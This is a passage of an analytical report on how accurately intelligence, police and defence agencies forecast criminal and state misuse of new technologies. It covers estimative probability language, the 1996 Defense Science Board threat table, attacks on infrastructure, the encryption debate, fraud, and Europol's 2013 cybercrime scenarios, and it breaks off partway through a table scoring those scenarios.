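# How well security agencies have anticipated misuse of emerging technologies

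## What counts as an agency forecast, and how can it be scored?

Intelligence and police agencies regularly warn the public about how criminals, terrorists and hostile states will misuse new technology. They warned about the internet in the 1990s, and later about small drones, 3D-printed guns, cryptocurrency and synthetic biology (the redesign of organisms and genetic material in the laboratory). Enough years have passed to compare many of these warnings with events. The comparison is difficult because many warnings lack a date or a specific attacker, or rely on a word like "could", which is consistent with any outcome.

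An agency forecast here means any public or leaked statement about future misuse made by or on behalf of an intelligence, police or defence body. Security companies' marketing reports and journalists' predictions do not count.

### Who makes the forecasts

The best-known American example is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the intelligence agencies must by law give Congress. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) finished the latest edition in March 2026 and focused on threats in the following year. Testimony also counts, such as *Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), in which Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, presented that assessment to the Senate's intelligence committee with the heads of the CIA, the FBI and two other agencies beside her.

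Britain publishes a National Risk Register. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials assess malicious risks, such as terrorist and cyber attacks, over the next two years, and storms and accidents over the next five.

Police agencies such as the FBI instead send other forces short bulletins, often about a single device or trick, which the public may see only after a leak. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has also used a scenario exercise, in which people look for threats in a set of invented but plausible futures. A scenario is harder to mark wrong than a plain prediction because its writers don't promise that it will come true.

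Governments also get forecasts from outside advisers. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, attached a threat assessment to its report on computer attacks, *Information Warfare* (1996). The board listed eleven kinds of attacker and attack, from incompetent users to a major strategic disruption of the United States, and marked which already existed, which were likely by 2005 and which were further off.

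Research institutes do similar work under contract. For *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government*, Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016) interviewed staff at eleven federal agencies and offices on behalf of the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Some of these offices looked up to five years ahead, some five to twenty, and a few as far as thirty. But many of the offices assigned to watch emerging technology spent their time on products already for sale, because analysts had too much to read and some technologies moved too fast for them. A fair share of official "forecasts" may therefore describe the present, even though they are worded as predictions.

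### Estimative language

Agencies seldom put a number on a forecast. Instead, they use estimative language, words such as "likely" or "almost certainly" that stand for a rough probability. Efforts to define those words more precisely go back to Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967.

In March 1951 Kent's office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

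Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that gave a percentage for each of five phrases, but they left out "possible". Kent pointed out that any horse in a ten-horse race can possibly win, even one with three legs. Analysts were to use "possible", or "may", "might" or "could", for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and Kent wanted "possible" to appear without any adjective.

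David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, reports how 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers interpreted such words. Nine in ten analysts put "probably" within ten points of 75 per cent. For "might", "could" and "possibly", the most common answer was 50 per cent, but answers varied too widely for Wark to call this agreement. People also interpreted phrases about time differently, with some taking "next few years" to mean two to three years and others two to five.

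Many of Kent's colleagues disliked the idea. One complained that quoting odds would make the CIA sound like a bookmaker's shop. Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet, according to *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on his career in the *Texas National Security Review*. The CIA's editors later wrote in a note to Kent's own essay that his attempt to quantify had not prevailed. The Defense Intelligence Agency did try percentages in some reports, starting in January 1976. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, found that most of the 128 readers who answered a survey liked the percentages, and that the agency kept using them until at least August 1977.

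Official rules came only after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Congress then required reviewers to check whether analysts express uncertainty properly, according to the National Intelligence University. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires American analysts who state a likelihood to choose from a list of words with percentage ranges. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a separate list for British analysts, which the government traces to military intelligence staff in the early 2000s.

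| Kent | ODNI | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain, about 93% | almost certain, 95–99% | almost certain, 95% or more |
| | very likely, 80–95% | highly likely, 80–90% |
| probable, about 75% | likely, 55–80% | likely, 55–75% |
| chances about even, about 50% | roughly even chance, 45–55% | realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% |
| probably not, about 30% | unlikely, 20–45% | unlikely, 25–35% |
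| | very unlikely, 5–20% | highly unlikely, 10–20% |
| almost certainly not, about 7% | almost no chance, 1–5% | remote chance, up to 5% |

The American and British scales differ slightly. An American "unlikely" can mean 45 per cent, which a British analyst would call a "realistic possibility". The American standards also have a large exemption for purely law-enforcement information, so a police analyst writing a bulletin can use "likely" without committing to any range.

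Analysts may not follow the scale closely. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, thinks they rarely consult it, and describes a reader who only needs to know that something is "likely, and more than probable", although "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing on the official scale.

Vague probability terms can mislead readers and make forecasts less accurate. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the odds of success at about 30 per cent but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance", which he took as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, recounts this episode and tests the effect of vagueness on a larger scale by rounding 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world politics into bands like those in the table. The rounded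 forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals.

### The scoring scheme

ODNI wants analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of what they foresee, partly so that others can check their judgments later. A scoring scheme can build on this by splitting each forecast into the actor, the act, the scale and the date. Scorers then compare these four parts with events and give the forecast one of five verdicts.

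| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Hit | The misuse occurred with roughly the actor, act, scale and date in the forecast |
| Partial hit | The misuse occurred, but with the wrong actor, scale or date |
| False alarm | The misuse did not occur within the stated time |
| Miss | A serious misuse occurred that the agency documents examined had not named |
| Open case | Nobody can score the warning yet, because its date has not come or because it gave only a low probability |

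Some judgment remains in "roughly" and in "serious", and two people could disagree over a borderline partial hit.

Whether a forecast counts as a false alarm depends on its estimative words. If no attack follows, an agency that called one "likely" has raised a false alarm, but an agency that called it "very unlikely" has not. A single false alarm is weak evidence against the forecaster, because on the American scale, events that analysts call likely should fail to happen between a fifth and almost half of the time. Calibration, the researchers' term for how well the words match the actual frequencies, can be judged only over many forecasts.

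Warnings that something "could" or "may" happen are hard to score. The agency deserves credit if the event happens as described, but if it doesn't, the case stays open because the agency never said it would. This favours the agencies, since such warnings can count as hits but almost never as false alarms.

Some correct forecasts are also easier to make than others. In its 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with ransomware groups (criminals who lock or steal data and demand payment), "almost certainly will continue malicious cyber activities". That forecast will be correct, but this was hardly in doubt. In the same assessment, the agencies projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. This forecast concerns arsenals rather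 than misuse, but it gives a number and a year and could turn out wrong.

### The keyboard sentence of 1990

In December 1990 a committee of the US National Research Council released a study of computer security, published as the book *Computers at Risk* (1991). Its best-known line warns that "tomorrow's terrorist may be able to do more damage with a keyboard than with ...". The Los Angeles Times' *Experts Call for Better Computer Security* (1990) quoted it the day after the release. The National Research Council is not a security agency, but the line had become part of the Pentagon's own case by 1996, when the Defense Science Board used it to open the threat assessment in *Information Warfare*.

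As a forecast, the sentence identifies an actor only loosely. The act is also vague, since "damage with a keyboard" could mean erased files, stolen money or a derailed train. The scale depends on whether the bomb is a pipe bomb or a truck full of explosives, and on whether one counts deaths or dollars. "Tomorrow" sets no deadline, so even a century without such an attack would not refute the sentence.

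"May be able to" makes the forecast even harder to score. On Kent's reading, "may" gives no odds. Wark's analysts mostly took it to mean about 50 per cent, in which case neither outcome would have counted against the committee. The phrase also concerns what a terrorist is able to do, so the forecast would not be refuted even if no terrorist ever tried. Because the forecast gives no date, it will remain an open case.

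A version that somebody could score might run like this:

> By the end of 2000, a non-state group with a political aim is likely (55 to 80 per cent) to kill at least ten people in the United States, or cause at least $100 million of damage there, in a single attack on computers that uses no explosives.

The figures are invented because the committee gave none, but each part of the forecast can now be tested. An attack of that size by such a group in 1998 would be a hit. The same attack by a foreign intelligence service, or by the group in 2004, would be a partial hit. If no such attack had happened by the end of 2000, readers in 2001 could have scored the forecast as a false alarm.

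The committee was trying to change policy rather than make a forecast that could be scored. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Fears 'Major Computer Disaster'* reported that the committee wanted a new foundation for information security, and a striking sentence probably served that aim better than a paragraph of thresholds would have.

### Limits of the public record

Most intelligence assessments are secret. The foreword to the 2026 assessment offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting", and a reviewer in The National Interest (2026) complained that the public text hedges on specific cyber operations already under way. Agencies do release old documents, but slowly. Kent's essay on clear wording was classified, and the CIA approved its release only in 1993.

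So the absence of a warning from a public document proves little about what an agency foresaw. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the assessment left out disinformation made with AI. But American intelligence officials had certainly thought about foreign influence campaigns. They had a centre for them, whose work Gabbard cut back in 2025, according to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*. A miss therefore shows only that the public documents lacked the right warning, and the agency may have had it in classified form.

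The same reorganisation left fewer long-range forecasts to score. Gabbard eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a report called *Global Trends* every four years. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) also reported the closure. Gabbard's office said the draft of the 2025 edition broke analytic standards and pushed a political agenda.

The forecasts that become public are also a biased sample. People leak frightening or embarrassing bulletins, and newspapers print them, but a memo concluding that a technology poses little danger is less likely to be leaked or reported. This can make agencies look more alarmist than they are. A warning can also look like a false alarm because it led people to prevent what it predicted.

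Listing many possible misuses makes a forecaster look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency names twenty independent misuses, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening within five years. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, and on average two will. If two do, the agency can cite them as hits, and the other eighteen won't count as false alarms if it said only that they "could" happen. Kent also warned that a reader who has met too many trivial "possibles" may not prepare for the one that matters.

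## Did the warnings of the 1990s about the internet come true?

The *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Information Warfare-Defense* (1996) includes a table of eleven attackers and attacks. A task force under Duane Andrews, a former Pentagon official, drew it up. The table is much easier to check against later events than the keyboard warning because it includes a date.

Officials in the 1990s also made two broader forecasts without dates. One was that hackers would attack the power grid, pipelines, telephones and other essential services. The other was that encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them, would put criminals beyond the reach of the police.

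### The Defense Science Board's table

The first three of the table's four columns are for threats that the Defense Intelligence Agency had confirmed, threats that probably existed but had not been confirmed, and threats likely by 2005. The main text labels the last column "Unlikely before 2005", but the threat appendix to the same report, *Information Warfare*, labels it "Beyond 2005". The first label means that the task force doubted a threat would appear within nine years, while the second could mean that it expected the threat after that. The main text deserves more weight because, according to the preface, the appendices do not represent the task force's consensus.

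Within each column the task force marked a threat as widespread or limited.

| Attacker or attack | Estimate in 1996 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent user | Widespread already | Not a forecast |
| Hacker | Widespread already | Not a forecast |
| Disgruntled employee | Widespread already | Not a forecast |
| Crook | Widespread already | Not a forecast |
| Organized crime | Limited already, widespread by 2005 | Hit |
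| Political dissident | Probably widespread already | Not a forecast |
| Terrorist group | Probably limited already, widespread by 2005 | False alarm |
| Foreign espionage | Limited already, widespread by 2005 | Hit |
| Tactical countermeasures against one US weapon or command system | Probably widespread already | Not a forecast |
| Orchestrated attack on a major US military mission | Limited by 2005, widespread later | False alarm for 2005, open case after that |
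| Major strategic disruption of the United States | Limited, and unlikely before 2005 | Open case |

Six of the eleven rows describe the world of 1996. The task force had good evidence for some of them. Its examples of hackers included a 16-year-old in Britain who had broken into an Air Force laboratory in 1994, and its examples of disgruntled or dishonest employees included an engineer at the telephone company MCI who sold 60,000 calling-card numbers to a crime ring. Its example of a political dissident was a man who urged people to flood the White House server with e-mail. There was less evidence for the row on tactical countermeasures. The closest case in the appendix is a test in which an Air Force officer got into the control systems of an American ship at sea.

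The task force's warning about organized crime came true. Its main example was a group that moved about $12 million out of Citibank accounts in 1994 after 18 months of preparation. In 2004, the US Secret Service arrested members of Shadowcrew, a website where some 4,000 people traded stolen card numbers and forged documents. Shadowcrew was a looser network than the "major organized crime operation" in the task force's definition, but crime of this kind was widespread by 2005.

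The warnings about foreign espionage also came true. Starting in about 1996, intruders whom investigators traced to Russia spent years copying files from the Pentagon, NASA and the Energy Department, in a case known as Moonlight Maze. The Defense Science Board later used the case as an example of a "low and slow" attack in a follow-up study. By 2005 American officials were also investigating a long series of thefts, which they called Titan Rain and traced to China.

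The warning about cyberterrorism was a false alarm. Jim Lewis, a technology official in the Clinton administration, pointed out in the 2000s that the world had seen more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since 1995 without any big headlines about cyberterrorism, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. Terrorists mostly used the internet for propaganda, recruitment and fundraising. One of the more serious exceptions came in 2015, when a hacker stole the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials and gave them to Islamic State, which published them as a list of targets.

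The task force's definition also covers a terrorist group "or nation state" that tries to influence American policy by isolated attacks. Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013, probably in response to sanctions. A generous reader could count the forecast as partly correct but wrong about the date, though few people reading a row labelled "Terrorist Group" would have expected this kind of attack.

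One warning from the 1990s was that orchestrated attacks on major US military missions would occur in limited form by 2005. Nobody has publicly described one, although the Pentagon might well keep such an attack secret. The nearest later case involved Ukrainian rather than American forces. In February 2022, an hour before Russia's invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military used.

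For the last row, the task force took "strategic" to mean events with a very broad impact, or events timed to stop the country from doing something essential, such as shipping troops through a port. Few members thought that the power failures across several southwestern states in the summer of 1996 qualified. The task force's threat panel argued that because American engineers could not work out how a failure in the telephone network would spread to other systems, a foreign attacker, who knew less, would find it even harder to plan such a chain of failures. The variety of equipment would also make an attack harder, since one method would not work everywhere. The panel therefore rated the risk as low for about the next decade, and no such disruption came. The row stays open only because the task force gave a low probability before 2005 and set no end date for the period after it.

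In both cases where the task force was right, the Defense Intelligence Agency had already confirmed a limited version of the threat, and the task force predicted more of it. The two false alarms concerned threats that nobody had confirmed by 1996. Four predictions are too few to prove a rule, but the task force was more accurate when it extended a trend than when it reasoned from what an enemy might want to do.

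The task force's figures for the present were weaker than the table. Government testers had attacked 26,170 unclassified Pentagon computers, and administrators noticed only 2 per cent of the successful break-ins and reported 5 per cent of those, or one in every thousand. The Pentagon's computer agency had recorded 210 real intrusions in 1995, so the task force suggested that the true number might be as high as 200,000. This assumes that administrators noticed and reported real intrusions at the same rate as the testers' break-ins. The appendix says that one attack in 500 was reported, which would put the total at 105,000.

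### "Electronic Pearl Harbor" and the 1997 commission

Andrews's task force asked for more than fifty actions and about $3 billion over five years. In his covering letter, Andrews complained that the board had now made similar recommendations three years in a row. The press, however, picked up the task force's warning that the country might one day face "an electronic Pearl Harbor" (Government Executive, 1997).

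The phrase compares a computer attack with Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, had already used it before Congress in 1991. The task force's appendix uses it in a heading, as a question. The evidence under that heading consists of free hacking tools, arrests of hackers, a survey of computer theft, the cloning of mobile phones and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. This is evidence of crime and weak security, but hardly of a coming surprise attack on the nation. Like the keyboard sentence, the warning has no deadline and remains unresolved.

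A second body, the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, viewed the same danger more calmly. President Clinton set it up in July 1996, with members from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and companies such as AT&T and IBM. It published its findings in *Critical Foundations* (1997). Its chairman, Robert Marsh, told Clinton that the commission saw "no electronic disaster around the corner", but that the ability to do harm was growing at an alarming rate. The commissioners also wrote that nobody was forecasting a sudden, major attack on the United States in the next few years.

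The warnings of the 1990s described physical attacks on physical weak points, not hacking, as "probably" still the most worrying threat. The banks' main weaknesses were physical, because a few payment and clearing centres stood close together. The most commonly named threat to computers was the insider, meaning someone with authorised access.

The commission's evidence of capability was weaker. It estimated that 17 million people had the skills for a cyber attack in 1996 and that 19 million would by 2002. Those figures came from counts of programmers and telecommunications staff, so they included almost everyone who wrote software for a living. They do not measure how many of these people wanted to attack anything or knew how a power station works.

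The incidents recorded by 1997 were small. *War in Cyberspace*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists several. In 1992 a disgruntled employee disabled a Californian refinery's alarm network, which then failed to warn neighbours of a toxic leak. In 1996 a hacker nearly shut down a New York internet provider for a week, cutting off 6,000 people and almost a thousand companies. In 1997 a Swedish teenager jammed emergency telephone lines in Miami, and a court fined him the equivalent of $345. One person could carry out such attacks, and although they could have cost lives, none came close to crippling a country.

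The computer industry's trade association, CCIA, attacked the commission for proposing sweeping measures while admitting that the government had no evidence of an imminent threat. CCIA asked why the government was acting if it had only anecdotes. This was a fair criticism of the evidence, but the commission argued for acting even without an imminent threat, because protection would cost more later.

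Several of the commission's less famous forecasts came true. It expected more states to develop offensive hacking, and they did. It expected computer crime against American businesses to keep growing in countries that did not prosecute it properly, which fits the Russian-speaking ransomware gangs of the 2010s and 2020s. It also warned that an organised campaign could run for some time before anyone recognised it. In 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. In each case the commission correctly forecast what would happen and who would do it, but it gave no dates, and the first two forecasts extended existing trends.

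### Attacks on infrastructure since 2010

The commission's most vivid warning was that the right command, sent to a power station's control computer, could be as devastating as a backpack full of explosives. The first publicly known attack of this kind was Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that had infected the controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. The American documents of the 1990s foresaw this type of attack but mostly described the United States as the victim rather than the attacker.

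Hackers caused the first confirmed blackout by cyberattack in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. They took remote control of operators' computers at three regional power companies and opened circuit breakers, leaving about 225,000 customers without electricity for up to six hours. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. A year later, a more automated attack on a substation cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The US Justice Department later charged officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, with both attacks.

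According to the indictment, the same officers released NotPetya in June 2017. They spread it through tampered updates to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. NotPetya reached far beyond Ukraine and wiped computers at companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The 1996 task force had noticed a weakness of this kind. Its list of technologies whose fragility nobody understood included a proposed future in which Microsoft would install updates on customers' computers without their active involvement.

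In the best-known American case, criminals used a stolen password in May 2021 to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast. They locked business computers, and the company itself shut the pipeline as a precaution. It stayed closed for five days, drivers queued for petrol in several states, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The 1997 commission had called pipelines a "huge, attractive, and largely unprotected target array", but it worried mainly about physical attacks on valves and pumps.

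More recent attackers have reached industrial controls without doing great harm. In April 2025 attackers opened a valve at a small Norwegian dam and let water run for about four hours. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. On 29 December 2025 attackers struck about thirty wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment and tried to wipe computers, but electricity and heating continued. The Polish government suspected Russia.

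The United States may have done more than its adversaries. After American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, President Trump hinted that they had used technical means to turn off the city's lights. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff named Cyber Command among the units that took part but did not say how the power had failed.

As forecasts of attacks on infrastructure, the warnings of 1996 and 1997 were partly right. Hackers did cut off electricity, disrupt fuel supplies and destroy machinery. But the first confirmed blackout caused by hackers came eighteen years after the commission reported, in Ukraine, and lasted only hours. In the United States, the attacks that most disrupted daily life came from criminals who wanted money.

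### The sceptics and their critics

Doubts about the electronic Pearl Harbor are nearly as old as the phrase. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998, George Smith described the standard story of nationwide blackouts, looted data and dead telephones, and observed that these scenarios had "remained just that-only scenarios". He thought the government's evidence was shaky. He was plainly right about the first decade or so after he wrote.

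Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, made a more general argument in a 2012 article and a book, both titled *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. Rid followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in holding that an act of war must be potentially lethal, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and have a political purpose. He argued that no known cyber attack met all three conditions, and that politically motivated hacking was a new form of sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers. H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for reviews of books on international security, credits Rid with careful attention to what "war" means and places him among several sceptics, including Erik Gartzke, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness.

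In *Cyber War Will Take Place*, John Stone replied that Rid had conflated force, violence and lethality. He argued that war requires force but that force need not kill. An air force that bombs an empty factory commits an act of war even if nobody dies. A computer attack that wrecked the same factory could therefore be an act of war too.

Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "war". If Stone is right, Stuxnet could qualify as an act of war, but it was still not comparable to Pearl Harbor. Rid's claim about the past is easier to check, and it has held up fairly well. Attacks such as those on Ukraine's grid fit his category of sabotage, and since 2022 Russia has done far more damage to that grid with missiles and drones than with code. However, after criminals attacked a laboratory company's computers in 2024, a London hospital trust concluded in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test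 had contributed to a patient's death. Rid would not call that attack war, because the criminals wanted money, but it weakens any suggestion that computer attacks are bloodless.

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton (2019) traced the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" through 25 years of American debate. They found that its meaning hardly changed and that it nearly always referred to catastrophic physical damage. Government officials did most to spread it, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically. In 2012, for example, Defence Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life.

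The two researchers' article about their study, *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (C4ISRNET, 2019), accepts that infrastructure needs better protection but calls the doom scenarios a dangerous distraction. Defenders of the phrase reply that the warnings may have led companies to fix weaknesses, and that Volt Typhoon's long presence in American networks suggests China has at least prepared for such an attack. American agencies say the group was getting ready to disrupt services in a crisis. The argument from Volt Typhoon is stronger because investigators found the intrusion. The claim that warnings led to fixes is almost impossible to test, and the poor security of many water and power companies decades after the first warnings counts against it.

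### Encryption and the police

Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI from 1993 to 2001, made a bolder forecast than the infrastructure panels. He wanted encryption products to include "key recovery", a spare key that police could obtain with a court order. In July 1997 he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that strong encryption without it "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He said this would happen, not just that it could, but he gave no date. Congress never required spare keys, and by 2000 the government had lifted most limits on the export of strong encryption, so his forecast can be fairly tested against what followed.

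The US courts publish a yearly count of wiretaps, which since 2001 has included the number that encountered encryption. For the first eleven years, no police force or prosecutor reported that encryption had prevented them from reading or hearing messages. The first four such cases came in 2012, fifteen years after Freeh's testimony. The number then rose quickly, as ordinary messaging apps began to encrypt everything by default. In 2019, encryption blocked investigators in more than 400 of the 3,225 wiretaps that judges authorised, or about one in seven.

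These counts probably understate the problem. Police who know a suspect uses an encrypted app may not ask a judge for a wiretap, so the case never enters the statistics. But investigators now have evidence that Freeh's agents largely lacked in 1997, such as location records, cloud backups and the contents of seized phones.

The FBI's figures, by contrast, were too high. Christopher Wray, a later director, said repeatedly that the bureau had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in one year. In May 2018 the FBI admitted to *The Washington Post* that it had counted some devices more than once because of a programming error across three databases. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Two months earlier, the Justice Department's inspector general had found that the FBI had not tried every way to open a dead terrorist's iPhone before it took Apple to court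 over the phone in 2016. An outside company eventually opened it.

Police have also found ways around encryption without breaking it. In 2020 French and Dutch police planted software on the phones of EncroChat, an encrypted service popular with drug traffickers, and read messages before the phones encrypted them. Europol had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests by June 2023. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, ANOM, through an informant. About 12,000 phones went to criminals in over a hundred countries, and police collected some 27 million messages before they revealed the operation in June 2021.

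Both successes depended on criminals buying special phones from a small supplier, so they don't show that police could do the same to Signal or WhatsApp, which are free and which hundreds of millions of innocent people also use. Freeh's forecast was therefore partly right. Criminals do use encryption that investigators cannot break, but this became common much later than he implied, and it has not devastated the fight against crime.

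Agencies still disagree about what should be done. In April 2024, Europe's police chiefs called on governments and companies to stop end-to-end encryption from blocking lawful access. With this encryption, even the company that carries a message cannot read it. In early 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British customers.

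American advice had moved in the other direction by then. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had entered several American telephone companies and reached some of the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps, the government's cyber defence agency told officials at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, by which it means encryption that a company can still unlock for a court. Cryptographers had warned in 1997 that a system of spare keys would attract intruders. The break-in was close to what they had feared, although wiretap systems are not stores of spare keys.

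### Fraud and election interference

The threat chapters of 1996 and 1997 barely mention online fraud against ordinary people. The task force did expect criminals of all kinds to turn to computers as money moved onto them, and it described impersonation as a very productive trick. But the victims it described were mostly institutions, such as Citibank, MCI and the Pentagon. The commission likewise considered thieves who would break into a company's systems. Neither group described what became the usual pattern, in which the criminal persuades a pensioner, a lonely person or an accounts clerk to send the money voluntarily.

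The FBI's complaint centre for internet crime recorded losses of about $17.8 million in 2001 and $16.6 billion in 2024, the latter from some 860,000 complaints. Recorded losses rose more than 900-fold partly because few victims in 2001 knew about the centre, which had opened only in 2000. The totals also leave out victims who were too embarrassed to complain. Fake investments alone accounted for more than $6 billion in 2024, and people aged 60 or over reported losing almost $5 billion. Under the scoring scheme, mass fraud against individuals is a miss. A lenient scorer might give a partial hit for "crook" and "organized crime", but someone reading those rows in 1996 would have protected the banks' computers without doing anything to protect their customers.

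The warnings of the 1990s more clearly failed to anticipate foreign interference in elections through social media. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran accounts that posed as American activists, and Facebook estimated that its posts may have reached 126 million people. Meanwhile GRU officers stole e-mails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and arranged for their publication. The theft fits the espionage row of the 1996 table, but the fake activists do not fit any row. The task force wrote about dissidents who spread their message online and about states that might influence American policy by "isolated attacks", but not about a state that pretended to be thousands of its rival's citizens. The companies that made such impersonation cheap did not yet exist; Facebook opened in 2004.

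Lawson and Middleton report a common argument that the fixation on a cyber Pearl Harbor left the United States watching for the wrong kind of attack when Russia struck. The argument is plausible, since officials had spent years preparing for explosions and blackouts. But the agencies had other reasons not to look for political manipulation online, including legal limits on monitoring Americans' political speech and a fear of appearing to take sides in a campaign. We can't know whether they would have noticed the fake accounts sooner if Schwartau had not used the Pearl Harbor comparison.

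The effect on voters is uncertain as well. A team led by Gregory Eady found in 2023 that 1 per cent of the Twitter users in its sample received 70 per cent of the exposure to the Russian accounts. It found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study did not cover Facebook or the stolen e-mails. The political consequences were still large, and other countries have faced similar campaigns. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign that they suspected a foreign state had supported.

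## How well did Europol's study of 2012 and 2013 foresee the cybercrime of 2020?

In July 2012 Europol (2012) announced that it would lead Project 2020, a study of how cybercrime might change over the next eight years. It worked with the International Cyber Security Protection Alliance (ICSPA), a group of companies that cooperates with police forces. According to ABI Research's *Project 2020* (2013), the City of London Police and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also took part. The resulting white paper, ICSPA's *Scenarios for the Future of Cybercrime*, came out in September 2013. Unlike most warnings from the 1990s, it has a date and a long list of specific crimes, so readers can check it item by item.

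### How the team built its scenarios

Victoria Baines, who ran the strategy team at Europol's cybercrime centre, led the work. Trend Micro, a security software company and ICSPA member, first summarised the main threats of 2012 from the industry's reports, producing a baseline of 22 features, including data-stealing programs, politically motivated hacking and attacks on mobile phones. Threat analysts, lawyers and other specialists at Europol then searched scientific abstracts and public material on emerging technologies for developments that might change crime. Two ICSPA workshops and further research on social, economic and political trends added to the findings.

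Next, the team mapped how these things depended on each other. In the scenarios, for example, some elderly people rely on medical implants that send data to a service provider, so a terrorist attack on a data hub can make them seriously ill. The team used the map to look for weak points and criminal opportunities, and turned these into three linked stories set in 2020. The first is about Kinuko, a 23-year-old who sees the internet through her contact lenses. The second is about a company that makes household robots, with wheels from Kinuko's workshop, and the communications provider it depends on. The third is about the government of South Sylvania, an invented middle-income country.

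Finally, a panel of experts from governments, international organisations, companies and universities commented on a draft. None of these steps produced a probability. Trend Micro also turned the stories into a nine-episode web drama, which its *Future Imperfect* describes as a whodunnit in the style of *Blade Runner*.

### The seventeen activities

Apart from the stories, the team listed seventeen activities that "may be more apparent" in "a truly converged 2020", where phones, homes, cars and even bodies share the same networks. The table compares each activity with events up to the end of 2020. Some of the evidence comes from Europol's yearly cybercrime report, *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2020* (2020). An activity that never appeared counts as an open case because the team wrote only "may".

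| Activity in the 2013 paper | Evidence up to the end of 2020 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Market for scramblers of mood recognition, remote presence and contactless technology | Shops sold card-blocking wallets legally, but no criminal trade in such scramblers is known | Open case |
| Highly distributed attacks that flood websites from the cloud | Attackers used hijacked Amazon servers in 2014, but the huge floods of 2016 came mostly from home cameras and video recorders | Partial hit |
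| Move from botnets (networks of hijacked machines) on devices to botnets in the cloud | Intruders mined cryptocurrency in Tesla's cloud account in 2018, but most botnets still ran on PCs and home devices | Partial hit |
| Mature illicit market for virtual items | Valve, which runs the games shop Steam, reported in 2015 that thieves were emptying about 77,000 accounts a month | Hit |
| Distributed "bulletproof" and criminal processing | Europol found criminals renting virtual servers from honest companies under false names | Hit |
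| Physical attacks on data centres and internet exchanges | A bomber in Nashville damaged an AT&T network building in December 2020, though investigators never established that it was his target | Partial hit |
| Electronic attacks on critical infrastructure | Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 | Hit |
| Theft and fraudulent generation of tiny payments | In 2018 American prosecutors charged eight people over fake views of online advertisements that had earned some $36 million | Hit |
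| "Bio-hacks" of login checks | From 2018 two fraudsters in China used doctored videos of faces to fool a tax office's face recognition | Partial hit |
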